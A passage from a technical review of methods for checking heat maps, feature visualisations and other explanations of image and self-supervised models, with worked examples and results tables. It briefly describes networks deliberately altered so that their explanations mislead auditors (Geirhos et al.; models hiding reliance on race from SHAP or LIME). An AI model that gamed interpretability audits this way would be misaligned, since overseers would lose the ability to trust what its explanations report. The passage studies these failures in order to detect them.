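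Maps from plain gradients did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, stayed much the same after the researchers randomised the upper layers. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which left no real relation between image and label to explain. Some methods again produced similar maps for the normal network and the one trained on shuffled labels.

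The maps that did not change looked good because they traced the outlines of the object. An edge detector, a simple filter with no learned parameters, produces a similar picture. Nie, Zhang and Patel had already explained this mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), showing that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, whatever the network's decision.

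Nauta and colleagues point out that a faithful heat map must pass the randomisation test, but that passing is not enough, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) went further in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showing that uninformative, noise-like maps can do very well on such tests. They also argued that randomising from the top leaves the scale of many activations intact, so some methods can justifiably produce similar maps afterwards. The test is therefore more useful for catching bad methods than for ranking the rest.

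A different weakness of synthetic visualisations is that they can be manipulated. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave a classifier a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the images produced during the optimisation, which look nothing like photographs. The circuit passes on a unit's normal signal for photographs and a different signal for synthetic images. The network kept its accuracy on ImageNet, but the researchers could make its units' visualisations show whatever they wanted.

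This required deliberate tampering, which matters mainly if a developer wants to deceive an auditor. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process synthetic visualisations very differently from natural images. A unit can become highly active for both through different paths in the earlier layers. If it does, the visualisation correctly shows what maximises the unit but may be a poor guide to what the unit does with real photographs.

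The usual interpretation of an attention map can be wrong even when the map is accurate. DINO's successor, DINOv2, performed better on most tasks, but its attention maps had bright specks in empty areas such as sky or plain walls. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the specks to about 2% of the tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times longer than the others. Probes trained on these tokens were worse than probes trained on ordinary tokens at recovering the patch's position or pixels, but much better at classifying the whole image.

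Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model stores information about the whole image in patches that have little information of their own. The model does attend to the wall, but this doesn't mean that anything about the wall is important. When they added a few spare tokens, called registers, to the input and retrained the model, the specks disappeared. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that a small set of neurons causes the long vectors, and achieved much the same effect in existing models by moving that activity to an extra, untrained token. DINOv3 has registers from the start, so its maps look cleaner partly because the storage has moved to tokens that the maps don't show.

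Attention maps for individual patches have a related problem. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* reports that DINO's attention tends to highlight the foreground object even when the patch being examined is in the background. If the map for a patch of grass highlights a dog, it can't show what makes the grass recognisable as grass.

*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) directly tested attention maps as explanations, using supervised and self-supervised transformers on four kinds of medical image, including polyps and bone fractures. Attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based heat map, but worse than explanation methods designed for transformers, which take account of more of the network than the attention weights. How well they did also depended on the setting.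 These mixed results seem reasonable, since attention weights are only one part of the network's computation.

### Viewers who see what they expect

Even when a method is sound and its pictures are not cherry-picked, someone has to interpret them. Adebayo and colleagues warned that a viewer is "at risk of confirmation bias when interpreting the highlighted edges" as the reason for a prediction. For example, a viewer who knows the photograph shows a bird will find the outline of a bird a satisfying explanation.

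Researchers can also make the reverse error of rejecting a faithful explanation because it looks wrong. Suppose that a heat map for the prediction "boat" highlights only the water. The explanation method may be bad, or it may be good and the model recognises boats by the water around them. Nauta and colleagues note that visual inspection can't separate these cases. If researchers prefer methods whose maps look sensible, they will tend to reject the ones that reveal a model's mistakes. Similarly, a sharp outline around a dog doesn't make an attention map more faithful, since good representations may well use the background.

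Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Laina and colleagues consider it subjective to ask people what a group of images has in common, even when several answers are averaged. In the human studies that Suh and colleagues read, researchers sometimes asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, and sometimes compared it with an explanation that was clearly worse. Expertise doesn't reliably help either. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood explanation methods they had helped design.

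### What heat maps have found

Looking is still useful, because a researcher who doesn't know what might be wrong with a model can't write a test for it, and a strange heat map may be the first hint. The best evidence for this in unsupervised learning comes from two studies of the "Clever Hans" effect, in which a model gives correct answers by relying on irrelevant cues. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for unintended gestures from his trainer.

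Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, studied models that learn what normal images look like and give a high score to anything unusual. They chose datasets in which the location of each anomaly was known, such as photographs of factory products with outlines around the defects. This gave them something to check the heat maps against. For each type of product they calculated

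Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, which is 100 for perfect detection and 50 for guessing. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heat map and the true defect region, also on a scale up to 100. On toothbrushes, a detector built on a pretrained network had a detection accuracy of 96.4 but a Clever Hans score of 76.0, so its explanation accuracy was only about 20.

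The score is useful as a warning, but it is a crude measurement. A detector that guesses can score 50 even though no one would mistake it for a good one. A perfect detector would also score 50 if its heat map evenly highlighted a quarter of the defect's pixels and nothing else, because the cosine similarity would be 1/√4 = 0.5. A low explanation accuracy could be the fault of the heat-map method rather than the detector.

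Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues supported the pictures with algebra for one type of model, kernel density estimation. It scores an image by its distance to the normal training images, with the nearest ones counting most. But in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, all these distances tend to be similar. The anomaly score then reduces approximately to ‖x − x̄‖² plus a constant, where x̄ is the average normal image, so any pixel that differs from the average adds to the score. This matches the heat maps of wooden surfaces, in which the grain dominated and the small holes that were the actual defects contributed little.

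Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, checked such findings by changing the images. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. One of their models, D2Neighbors, also detects defects by measuring how far an image is from normal images. They used LRP to divide its score among pixels and among spatial frequencies, which separate fine detail from broad shapes. Much of the score came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from fine detail in the background.

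If this reading was correct, removing fine detail should hurt the model even when the defects stay visible. The researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths the transitions between pixels. The model then missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. When they added a blurring step before the model to remove fine detail in all conditions, the F1 score was 0.94 with the old method and 0.93 with the new one. Because the new method improved image quality, an engineer without the frequency analysis would have had little reason to expect trouble.

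Encoders required another technique, because they have no single output to explain. Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity between two images instead. If Φ(x) is the representation of image x, the similarity of x and x′ is the dot product

y = Σ_k Φ_k(x) Φ_k(x′)

Their method, BiLRP, draws an LRP map of each unit k for both images, multiplies every entry of one map by every entry of the other, and adds up the results over all units:

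BiLRP(y) = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

For example, suppose that a representation has one unit, and its value is 2 for each of two X-rays. Suppose also that, in both, LRP attributes 1.5 of this value to a printed caption and 0.5 to the lungs. The similarity is 2 × 2 = 4. The caption–caption pair contributes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 of this, which is more than half, while the two mixed pairs contribute 0.75 each and the lungs–lungs pair contributes 0.25. With real images, the researchers draw lines between the pairs of patches that contribute most.

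One study applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP that is unsupervised only in the sense that it trains on captions written by people instead of category labels. For pairs of chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19, the similarity the model found came from text-like markings that appeared in both images. A classifier trained on the representation had 88.6% accuracy averaged over the two classes, but its accuracy differed between the two collections the X-rays came from. It made no errors on the older collection, which contained no COVID-19 cases. On the newer collection, which included patients with and without COVID-19, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without the disease.

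The gap between the sources is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the markings caused the false alarms. The mixed collection contributed only 25 negative images to the test set, so 40% is about ten X-rays. A more direct check would be to erase the markings and see whether the errors disappear.

Kauffmann and colleagues came closer to this with ordinary photographs. They compared CLIP with SimCLR, Barlow Twins (which also learns from altered copies of images) and a supervised network. For two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that CLIP relied on a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. For fish, all three unsupervised models responded to the people holding them. They then trained classifiers on each representation for 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They tested the truck classifiers again with a logo inserted into every image, and the fish classifiers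 on only the images that included people, rebalanced across the classes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is the most convincing in the study. The pictures suggested that a logo would hurt CLIP but not SimCLR or Barlow Twins, and tests confirmed this. The researchers also removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most strongly to text, which raised accuracy with the logos from 80.5% to 85.0%. Because this corrected the encoder itself, other classifiers built on it could benefit without separate corrections.

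The fish result is more mixed. SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost 3.6 and 7.5 points, clearly more than the supervised network's 2.0. But CLIP lost only 2.7, although BiLRP had shown it responding to faces and ignoring the fish. CLIP was still almost as accurate as the supervised network on photographs with people in them, so its representation must have contained a good deal of information about fish that the heat maps did not show.

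## Can a heat map of a representation be scored without labels?

A heat map's faithfulness can be scored without labels, at least roughly, by hiding the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the representation changes. The hard part is deciding what to replace the hidden pixels with, because this choice can change which heat map scores best.

### Turning a vector into one number

Crabbé and van der Schaar start with a classifier. One can draw a heat map for every class and add the maps together, weighting each by the probability of its class. A thousand maps per image would be slow, but many heat-map methods are linear, meaning that the map of a sum of outputs equals the sum of their maps. One can therefore add up the weighted outputs first and draw a single map. For an encoder f, Crabbé and van der Schaar do the same but use the values of the latent units as weights. The number to explain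 becomes

g_x(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩ = Σ_j f_j(x) f_j(x̃)

where x is the original image and x̃ is any altered version of it. The weights f_j(x) stay fixed, so a unit that is inactive on the original image adds nothing. Any linear method can then treat g_x as if it were a class score.

For example, take an encoder with three inputs and two units, f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₃), and the input x = (1, 1, 2). The representation is (2, 2), so

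g_x(x̃) = 2(x̃₁ + x̃₂) + 2x̃₃

The gradient is 2 for each input. A simple attribution method multiplies each gradient by the input's value, giving scores of 2, 2 and 4. These sum to 8, the squared length of the representation (2² + 2²).

This is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores for a function add up to its value minus a constant baseline. Since g_x(x) = ⟨f(x), f(x)⟩, the scores for a representation add up to ‖f(x)‖² − b₀. The baseline b₀ is zero in the example. For Integrated Gradients, it is the value of g_x at a chosen reference input, such as a black image. Completeness doesn't ensure that the scores divide the total correctly, since scores of 8, 0 and 0 would also add up to 8.

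The scores don't depend on the choice of axes, which training doesn't determine. Rotating the example's representation by 45 degrees turns (2, 2) into (2.83, 0), but g_x and the scores stay the same. For the same reason, the map can't help identify what a particular unit stands for.

### Hiding pixels and measuring the shift

To test the scores, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the highest-scoring inputs with baseline values and measured the distance between the old and new representations. In the example, the input with the highest score, x₃, also has the largest effect. Setting it to zero moves the representation from (2, 2) to (2, 0), a distance of 2, while setting x₁ to zero moves it by only 1.

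They ran the test on three models: an autoencoder that removes noise from handwritten digits, an autoencoder that reconstructs heartbeat recordings, and SimCLR trained on small colour photographs. The representation moved quickly as they hid the first few inputs, then more slowly, and it moved significantly further than when they hid random inputs. Integrated Gradients did best on all three models.

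Random masking is a sensible comparison because it controls for how much of the image is missing, but it doesn't control for the shape of the gaps. High-scoring pixels may lie next to each other, so masking them leaves a large hole, while masking random pixels leaves scattered dots. An encoder may respond differently to the two shapes regardless of how important the missing pixels are.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also used the maps to compare encoders. They trained three autoencoders on handwritten digits, one to reconstruct them, one to remove noise and one to fill in missing parts. They took a fourth encoder from a classifier trained with labels. The average correlation between two encoders' heat maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, about the same as the typical correlation between the places two people look in a picture. Training with labels changed the maps about as much as switching from one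 unsupervised task to another.

They conclude that different training tasks produce representations that aren't interchangeable. This is plausible, but the correlations alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the task. Estimating that also requires knowing how well the maps agree for two encoders trained on the same task from different random starting weights.

### Random masks

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, use masking to draw the heat map in the first place. They cover the image with a random mask M, whose entries run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and calculate the cosine similarity s between the representations of the masked and the full image. After N masks, the importance of pixel (i, j) is

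R_ij = (1/N) Σ_n s_n M_ij(n)

A pixel gets a high score if the representation tends to stay close to the original when that pixel is visible. Suppose a photograph consists of a dog and some grass, each visible half the time. The representation's similarity to the original is 1 when both are visible, 0.9 with only the dog, 0.3 with only the grass and 0 with neither. Over the four equally likely masks, the dog scores (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475 and the grass scores (1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.325.

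Real images have far too many possible masks to try them all, so Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 per image. They proved that N masks keep the error of a score below t with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

*RELAX: Representation Learning Explainability* states that 3,000 masks guarantee an error below 0.01 with 99% probability, but its formula requires about 26,500. With 3,000 masks, the formula guarantees only an error below about 0.03. The actual error may be smaller, since the formula covers the worst case, but small differences between pixels in a RELAX map may be noise.

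RELAX also gives each pixel an uncertainty, which measures how much the similarity varies across the masks that leave the pixel visible. In the example, the similarity is 1 or 0.9 when the dog is visible and 1 or 0.3 when the grass is visible, so the grass gets a higher uncertainty. However, the example includes every possible mask, so neither score is in doubt. The grass's uncertainty is higher only because some of the masks that leave it visible hide the dog.

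*REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) raises the related objection that it can be clear that a pixel is important even when its exact score is uncertain. For example, if pixels with scores above 2 count as important, a pixel with a score of 5.6 ± 1.2 is certainly important. The method therefore runs RELAX ten times and counts a pixel as important in a run if its score is above that run's average. It then estimates the probability p that the pixel is important and measures the uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5.

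When REPEAT estimates p, each time a pixel passes the threshold it counts as its score divided by the highest score in the image, rather than as 1. A pixel with half the highest score in all ten runs therefore gets p = 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty, even if it passed the threshold every time. This seems to bring back part of the problem that REPEAT was meant to solve.

REPEAT still did much better than RELAX in tests of the uncertainty maps. It was the only one of five methods to pass a variant of the weight-randomisation test, in which a trained network should produce more concentrated maps than a random one. Another test used uncertainty to separate ordinary photographs from satellite images, which should be more uncertain because they are unfamiliar. With a ResNet-50 encoder, REPEAT scored 1.000 and RELAX 0.000, where 0.5 is guessing. RELAX therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly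 but in the wrong direction, giving the satellite images lower uncertainty. All the encoders in these tests came from classifiers trained with labels, so the results may not carry over to self-supervised ones.

The main tests of RELAX's importance scores also relied on labels. For SimCLR, RELAX's highest-scoring pixel fell on a labelled object in 68.7% of photographs from one dataset, compared with 59.9% for a gradient-based map. This comparison unduly favours RELAX, because the gradient map averages the gradients of all units and therefore depends on the choice of axes. In the three-input example, the averaged gradient is 0.5 for every input, but after the 45-degree rotation it is 0 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.71 for x₃. Crabbé and van der Schaar's inner product would have been a fairer baseline.

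To measure faithfulness, Wickstrøm and colleagues checked whether the pixels' scores matched their effect on AlexNet, a supervised classifier. RELAX again beat the gradient maps. But the maps were supposed to explain SimCLR, not AlexNet, so this result shows that the highlighted pixels are useful for classification and gives little evidence about whether SimCLR used them.

### Similar to what?

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that these methods explain only why an image is similar to itself. A user may want to know why an X-ray resembles abnormal X-rays more than normal ones. Their method, COCOA, lets the user choose a corpus of images to compare with and a foil, a second set to contrast with the first. The number to explain is

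γ(x) = (average cosine similarity to the corpus) − (average cosine similarity to the foil)

Suppose a photograph of a dog has an average similarity of 0.8 to a corpus of dogs and 0.3 to a foil of random photographs, so the difference, γ, is 0.5. If hiding the dog's face lowers the corpus similarity to 0.5 and leaves the foil similarity unchanged, γ falls to 0.2 and the face gets credit. If hiding a patch of sky lowers both similarities by 0.1, γ stays at 0.5 and the sky gets no credit. Subtracting the foil similarity in effect removes whatever the photograph's representation has in common with those of most images. This can matter a lot for an encoder with units that are highly active on every photograph.

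Lin and colleagues used about 100 corpus images and 1,500 foil images, though a single corpus image could work well. With CLIP, a caption such as "This is a photo of a zebra" can replace the corpus.

The maps were evaluated with two widely used tests. The deletion test replaces pixels with a blurred version of the image, starting with the most important, and tracks how a chosen number falls. The insertion test starts with the blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. Each test's score is the area under its curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

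When the chosen number was γ, COCOA outperformed the other methods in every comparison. Lin and colleagues call this "perhaps unsurprising", since γ is what COCOA explains. Crabbé and van der Schaar's test has a milder form of the same problem, because it measures movement in the same representation space in which their inner product is defined. For a more independent test, Lin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the representations and tracked its probability for the corpus class. The table shows results for SimSiam, another self-supervised encoder, when the image belonged to the corpus class and when it didn't.

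| Order of pixels | Same class, insertion | Same class, deletion | Other class, insertion | Other class, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX | 0.630 | 0.283 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| COCOA | 0.663 | 0.256 | 0.107 | 0.031 |
| Random | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

RELAX does nearly as well as COCOA when the image and the corpus share a class, but worse than a random ordering of the pixels when they don't. The pixels that make a dog look like itself are unlikely to make it look like a cat, so this result isn't a failure of RELAX. A heat map can be judged only as an answer to a particular question, which the user has to choose.

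The independent test still requires labels, because its linear classifier needs them. COCOA also has no meaningful similarity to explain if the encoder has learned nothing about the corpus, whichever corpus is chosen. Lin and colleagues suggest using a separate method to check for this.

### Scoring a probe's heat map

Researchers can also score the heat maps of a probe's predictions with the usual tests for classifiers. Gairola and colleagues, whose two equivalent probes produced very different maps, used the same grid test to measure how much the probe's training matters in practice. In this test, a good map highlights the photograph of the right class. They trained each probe on a ResNet-50 encoder with either the standard softmax loss or binary cross-entropy, and used LRP to produce the maps.

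| Encoder | Softmax loss | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

The self-supervised encoders DINO, MoCo v2 and BYOL are within 4 points of one another with the softmax loss, but DINO and BYOL are 26 points apart with binary cross-entropy. The encoders are frozen, so all of this change comes from the probes. A researcher who used only the softmax loss might conclude that the three representations are equally easy to explain.

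A more complex probe can also raise the score. Gairola and colleagues replaced DINO's linear probe with a three-layer probe made of B-cos layers, which encourage weights to align with their inputs. The grid score for Integrated Gradients rose from 70% to 89%, and accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%. Ordinary multi-layer probes, however, consistently lowered the grid score on ImageNet.

These are real improvements for an engineer who will use the probe, since the encoder and the probe together are the model that makes decisions. But they are a reason for caution when comparing encoders, because a three-layer probe does more of the computation itself and its heat maps therefore provide less information about the representation. Such comparisons should at least use the same kind of probe and loss for every encoder and check whether the ranking stays the same with a different loss.

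### What replaces a hidden pixel?

Image files have no value for "missing", so every masking test has to replace the pixels it hides with something, called the baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied how much the baseline affects the scores of supervised classifiers. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 heat-map methods with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using 11 baselines that included black, the average value, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline.

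They also proved that the best method changes with the baseline even when the model is linear. The three-input encoder shows how this affects representations. Setting each input to zero in turn moves the representation by 1, 1 and 2, which is proportional to the gradient-times-input scores of 2, 2 and 4. Adding the same amount of noise to any one input moves the representation by the same distance, which matches the plain gradient of 2, 2 and 2. Both maps are correct, but gradient-times-input describes what each input's current value contributes, while the plain gradient describes how sensitive the representation is to a small disturbance.

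Unlike the deletion test, the insertion test ranked the methods in much the same order whatever the baseline. Picard and colleagues attribute this to the images the test uses. It starts from an image that is all baseline, and about 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data. A method does well if it quickly brings the image back to something the network recognises. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles strange images more than how it handles photographs.

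A better baseline is hard to choose because the standard ones that remove more information also produce stranger images. A generative model can fill the removed region with something realistic, but that can put the information back. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The heat map correctly highlights the snow, but the generative model replaces it with more snow, so the prediction doesn't change and the test would penalise a faithful map.

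They propose constructing an image that sets the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, and using its pixels as the baseline. This gave a better trade-off in their tests, but it's not obvious how to apply it to RELAX or COCOA, since both use cosine similarity, which is undefined for a zero vector. For many self-supervised encoders, there is also no reason to think a zero vector means "no information".

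Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that RELAX's masks shift the distribution of pixel values, but report that this didn't affect the explanations in their experiments. The problem probably varies between encoders. A masked autoencoder is trained on images with most patches missing, so removing whole patches should disrupt it less than it disrupts SimCLR. Until someone establishes which baseline suits a given encoder, a claim that one heat map is more faithful than another should hold under several baselines.

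### Using only real data

Rawal and colleagues object to testing models on artificial inputs and avoid altered inputs altogether. They show that one can turn many masking-type scores into an explanation method that is guaranteed to get the best result on that score. If a score rewards importance values that predict the model's response to small random changes, one can fit the values to those responses, roughly as the popular method LIME does.

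Their alternative, AXE, keeps only the n inputs that an explanation ranks highest. It finds the real data points most similar to the original point on those inputs, and uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to guess its output for the original. The score is the share of correct guesses.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). If an explanation for the point (2, 2) picks X₁, the neighbours come from the clusters around (2, 2) and (2, −2). They all have output 1, so the guess is right. If it picks X₂, the neighbours come from the clusters around (2, 2) and (−2, 2), whose outputs are split between 1 and 0, so the guess is no better than chance.

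Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that relied on a protected attribute, such as race, but were built to make SHAP or LIME highlight a harmless feature instead. AXE scored the accurate explanation above the misleading one in all ten comparisons. Of two scores based on altering inputs, one failed to do so in three comparisons and the other in seven.

If X₂ were always equal to X₁, AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that picked X₂, even though the model ignores X₂. This weakness matters for images because neighbouring pixels are often nearly equal and an object often appears with the same background. AXE could therefore give a high score to a map that highlights the water around a boat when the model uses only the hull. To tell whether the model uses the hull or the water, one has to show it a boat without water, which is the kind of unusual input that AXE avoids.

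AXE is also designed for tables of data and yes-or-no predictions. One could adapt it to an encoder by guessing the neighbours' average representation instead of a class. But the pixel in row 40, column 60 can show a dog's ear in one photograph and a cloud in another, so comparing photographs pixel by pixel would rarely find useful neighbours.

### Pointing to training examples instead

Some researchers explain a representation by relating it to training examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted two families of methods for this. Loss-based methods estimate how the training loss on a test image would change if one example had been left out of training, counting only the effect through the encoder's weights. They have no obvious extension to contrastive training, whose loss compares pairs of images. Representation-based methods find training examples whose representations are close to the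 test image's representation or can be combined to reproduce it.

Crabbé and van der Schaar checked the results by comparing labels. For each of 1,000 test inputs, the highest-scoring training examples shared the input's label much more often than the lowest-scoring ones did. Different encoders picked very different examples, and the correlations between their scores were only 0.06 to 0.12.

Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation*, go further and call heat-map explanations ill-defined for self-supervised learning, because there is no prediction to explain. That seems too strong, since the inner product and COCOA's γ are both well-defined numbers. The difficulty is that the training gives no reason to choose one over the other.

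Their method, KREPES, approximates a trained network with a simpler model that computes a representation as a weighted sum of similarities to selected training examples, called landmarks:

f(x) = Σ_l k(x_l, x) A_l

The similarity k is high when small changes to the network's weights would affect its outputs for both inputs in similar ways. The influence of landmark x_l on a new input x is

influence = k(x_l, x) × ‖ΔA_l‖

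where ΔA_l is how far the self-supervised training objective shifts that landmark's weights from a starting point based only on the similarities. A landmark with a similarity of 0.9 and a shift of 0.2 has an influence of 0.18, while one with a similarity of 0.6 and a shift of 0.5 has an influence of 0.30. The most similar example is therefore not always the most influential.

On a large census dataset, the most influential landmark had the same income label as the test person 87.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the nearest neighbour in the encoder's representation space. On a dataset of forest types, the figures were 77.2% and 55.0%. These checks use labels again, and they assume that a good explanation points to examples of the same class. If an encoder groups photographs by background, a faithful explanation should point to examples with the same background, but it would score lower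 on this test when those examples belong to a different class.

Zarvandi and colleagues also removed the ten most influential landmarks and measured the effect on a classifier that uses an input's 50 nearest neighbours. Its confidence fell by 0.045 to 0.081, while removing ten random landmarks lowered it by about 0.001 at most. But random landmarks are unlikely to be among the 50 neighbours, so removing them would rarely have any effect. Removing the ten nearest neighbours would be a much stronger baseline.

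KREPES can also show which properties a representation preserves. For each feature in a table, Zarvandi and colleagues measured how well people agree with their influential landmarks and subtracted their agreement with random landmarks. In the census data, gender and family relationship scored far higher than education and occupation, so an encoder trained without labels may still organise people by gender. The size of the gap is less certain because the maximum score depends on the kind of feature. Random pairs agree 0.5 on average on an evenly split yes-or-no feature, which limits the score to 0.5, but they agree 0.67 on a feature spread evenly over a numerical range, which limits it to 0.33.

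### Faithful maps that people can't use

A heat map can pass every masking test and still be hard to understand. When Lin and colleagues explained CLIP's whole representation of a mountain landscape, the pixels marked as important were scattered over the mountain and the clouds, and they couldn't tell which mattered more. The scattered map may well be accurate, since the representation presumably contains information about both. COCOA's maps for "mountain rather than clouds" were much tidier because they left most of that information out.

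Even a clear heat map shows only which parts of an image affect the representation. If the map highlights a dog's face, the representation might depend on the breed, the colour of the fur or the direction the dog is looking. Masking the face would change the representation in all three cases, so the masking test can't distinguish between them.

In the RELAX study, Wickstrøm and colleagues asked 13 participants to choose their preferred map for each of 10 images, and 108 of the 130 votes went to RELAX or its variant that removes uncertain pixels. Some participants said they preferred maps that focused on objects to ones that focused on edges. These votes measure plausibility. To measure comprehensibility, the researchers would have had to ask participants to use the maps, for example to predict whether hiding a bird in the background would move the representation more than hiding the branch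 it sits on.

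## Can human judgement be turned into a repeatable measurement?

Researchers can get repeatable numbers from human judgement if they give people a task with a right answer instead of asking what they think of a picture. The right answer comes from the model. For example, a unit was more active on one photograph than on another, and participants who have seen an explanation of the unit must say which. People can't do this reliably with an explanation that is clear but wrong, or one that is right but incomprehensible, so the task tests a little of both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives a general formula:

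explanation utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The result depends heavily on which questions the researcher asks. In some of the experiments below, changing the questions moved the same model's score by more than 30 percentage points.

### Finding the intruder

An early version of this idea came from topic models, which learn from unlabelled documents. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and users had typically assumed that the lists meant something. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) tested that assumption with a task called word intrusion. Mayhew (2013) lists the steps in slides on the paper. The researcher picks a topic at random, takes its five most probable words, adds an intruder that is improbable in this topic but probable in another, and shuffles the six words. A participant might see "goal,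 league, oven, coach, match, team" and has to find the intruder.

Participants see five of a topic's top words plus one intruder and pick the odd one out, so someone who guesses will be right one time in six. If the topic is about football and the intruder is "oven", most people will pick it, but if the topic's top words mix football with tax law, they will disagree about which word is the odd one out. The intruder has to be a common word in another topic because participants could otherwise just pick the rarest word.

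Chang and colleagues found that topic models that were better at predicting new documents sometimes had less meaningful topics. A measure of fit could therefore not replace the participants. Researchers then looked for an automatic score that could, and settled on coherence, which checks how often a topic's top words occur together in a large reference collection. A common version is

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

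where p(a) is the share of passages that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose that "goal" and "league" each appear in 1% of passages. If they appear together in 0.5% of passages, their score is log(50)/−log(0.005) = 0.74. If they appear together only as often as chance would predict, it is 0. A topic's coherence is the average over pairs of its top words.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, pointed out that researchers had developed automatic coherence scores for older topic models and never checked them against human judgement for the newer neural ones. They compared one classical and two neural models on two datasets, using automatic coherence and two human tests, word intrusion and direct ratings of topics. The automatic scores showed one model to be better in cases where the human tests showed no clear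 winner. The neural models' apparent gains in coherence may therefore not have made their topics easier for people to understand.

### Learning a cluster from ten photographs

Word intrusion needs words, and an image encoder produces none. Laina and colleagues, who found that people could learn to recognise many clusters that matched ImageNet poorly, used photographs instead. A participant sees ten reference images R, drawn at random from a cluster X, and two query images. One query, x₀, comes from the same cluster and the other, x₁, does not. A coin flip z decides the order in which they appear, and the participant h has to work out which query belongs with the ten. The cluster's coherence is the probability of a correct answer:

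C(X) = P[h(R, x_z, x_{1−z}) = z]

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Participants don't have to name what the images share, so a cluster can score well even if its theme is hard to put into words.

To measure whether words are enough, the researchers replaced the ten images with a short description D and kept the same queries. They call the result describability:

C(X, D) = P[h(D, x_z, x_{1−z}) = z]

The study tested two self-supervised methods on ImageNet. SeLa learns a representation and a set of clusters together. MoCo is a contrastive method without clusters of its own, so the study applied k-means to its representations. Each method had 3,000 clusters. The study used 12,000 different tasks and 25,829 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Three people answered each task, giving about 36,000 answers.

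Laina and colleagues grouped the clusters by purity, which measures how well a cluster matches ImageNet's labels:

purity = 1 − H / log K

Here K is the number of labels, 1,000, and H is the entropy of the labels in the cluster, which is zero if all the images share one label. The scale is less intuitive than it looks, because a cluster split evenly between two labels has a purity of 0.90, and one split evenly among 32 labels still has 0.50.

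The table shows coherence in percent for four of the seven purity ranges. Each figure comes from 600 answers about ten clusters. "Random" means the wrong query could be any image outside the cluster, and "hard" means it came from the other cluster with the closest average representation.

| Purity | SeLa, random | SeLa, hard | MoCo, random | MoCo, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
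| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

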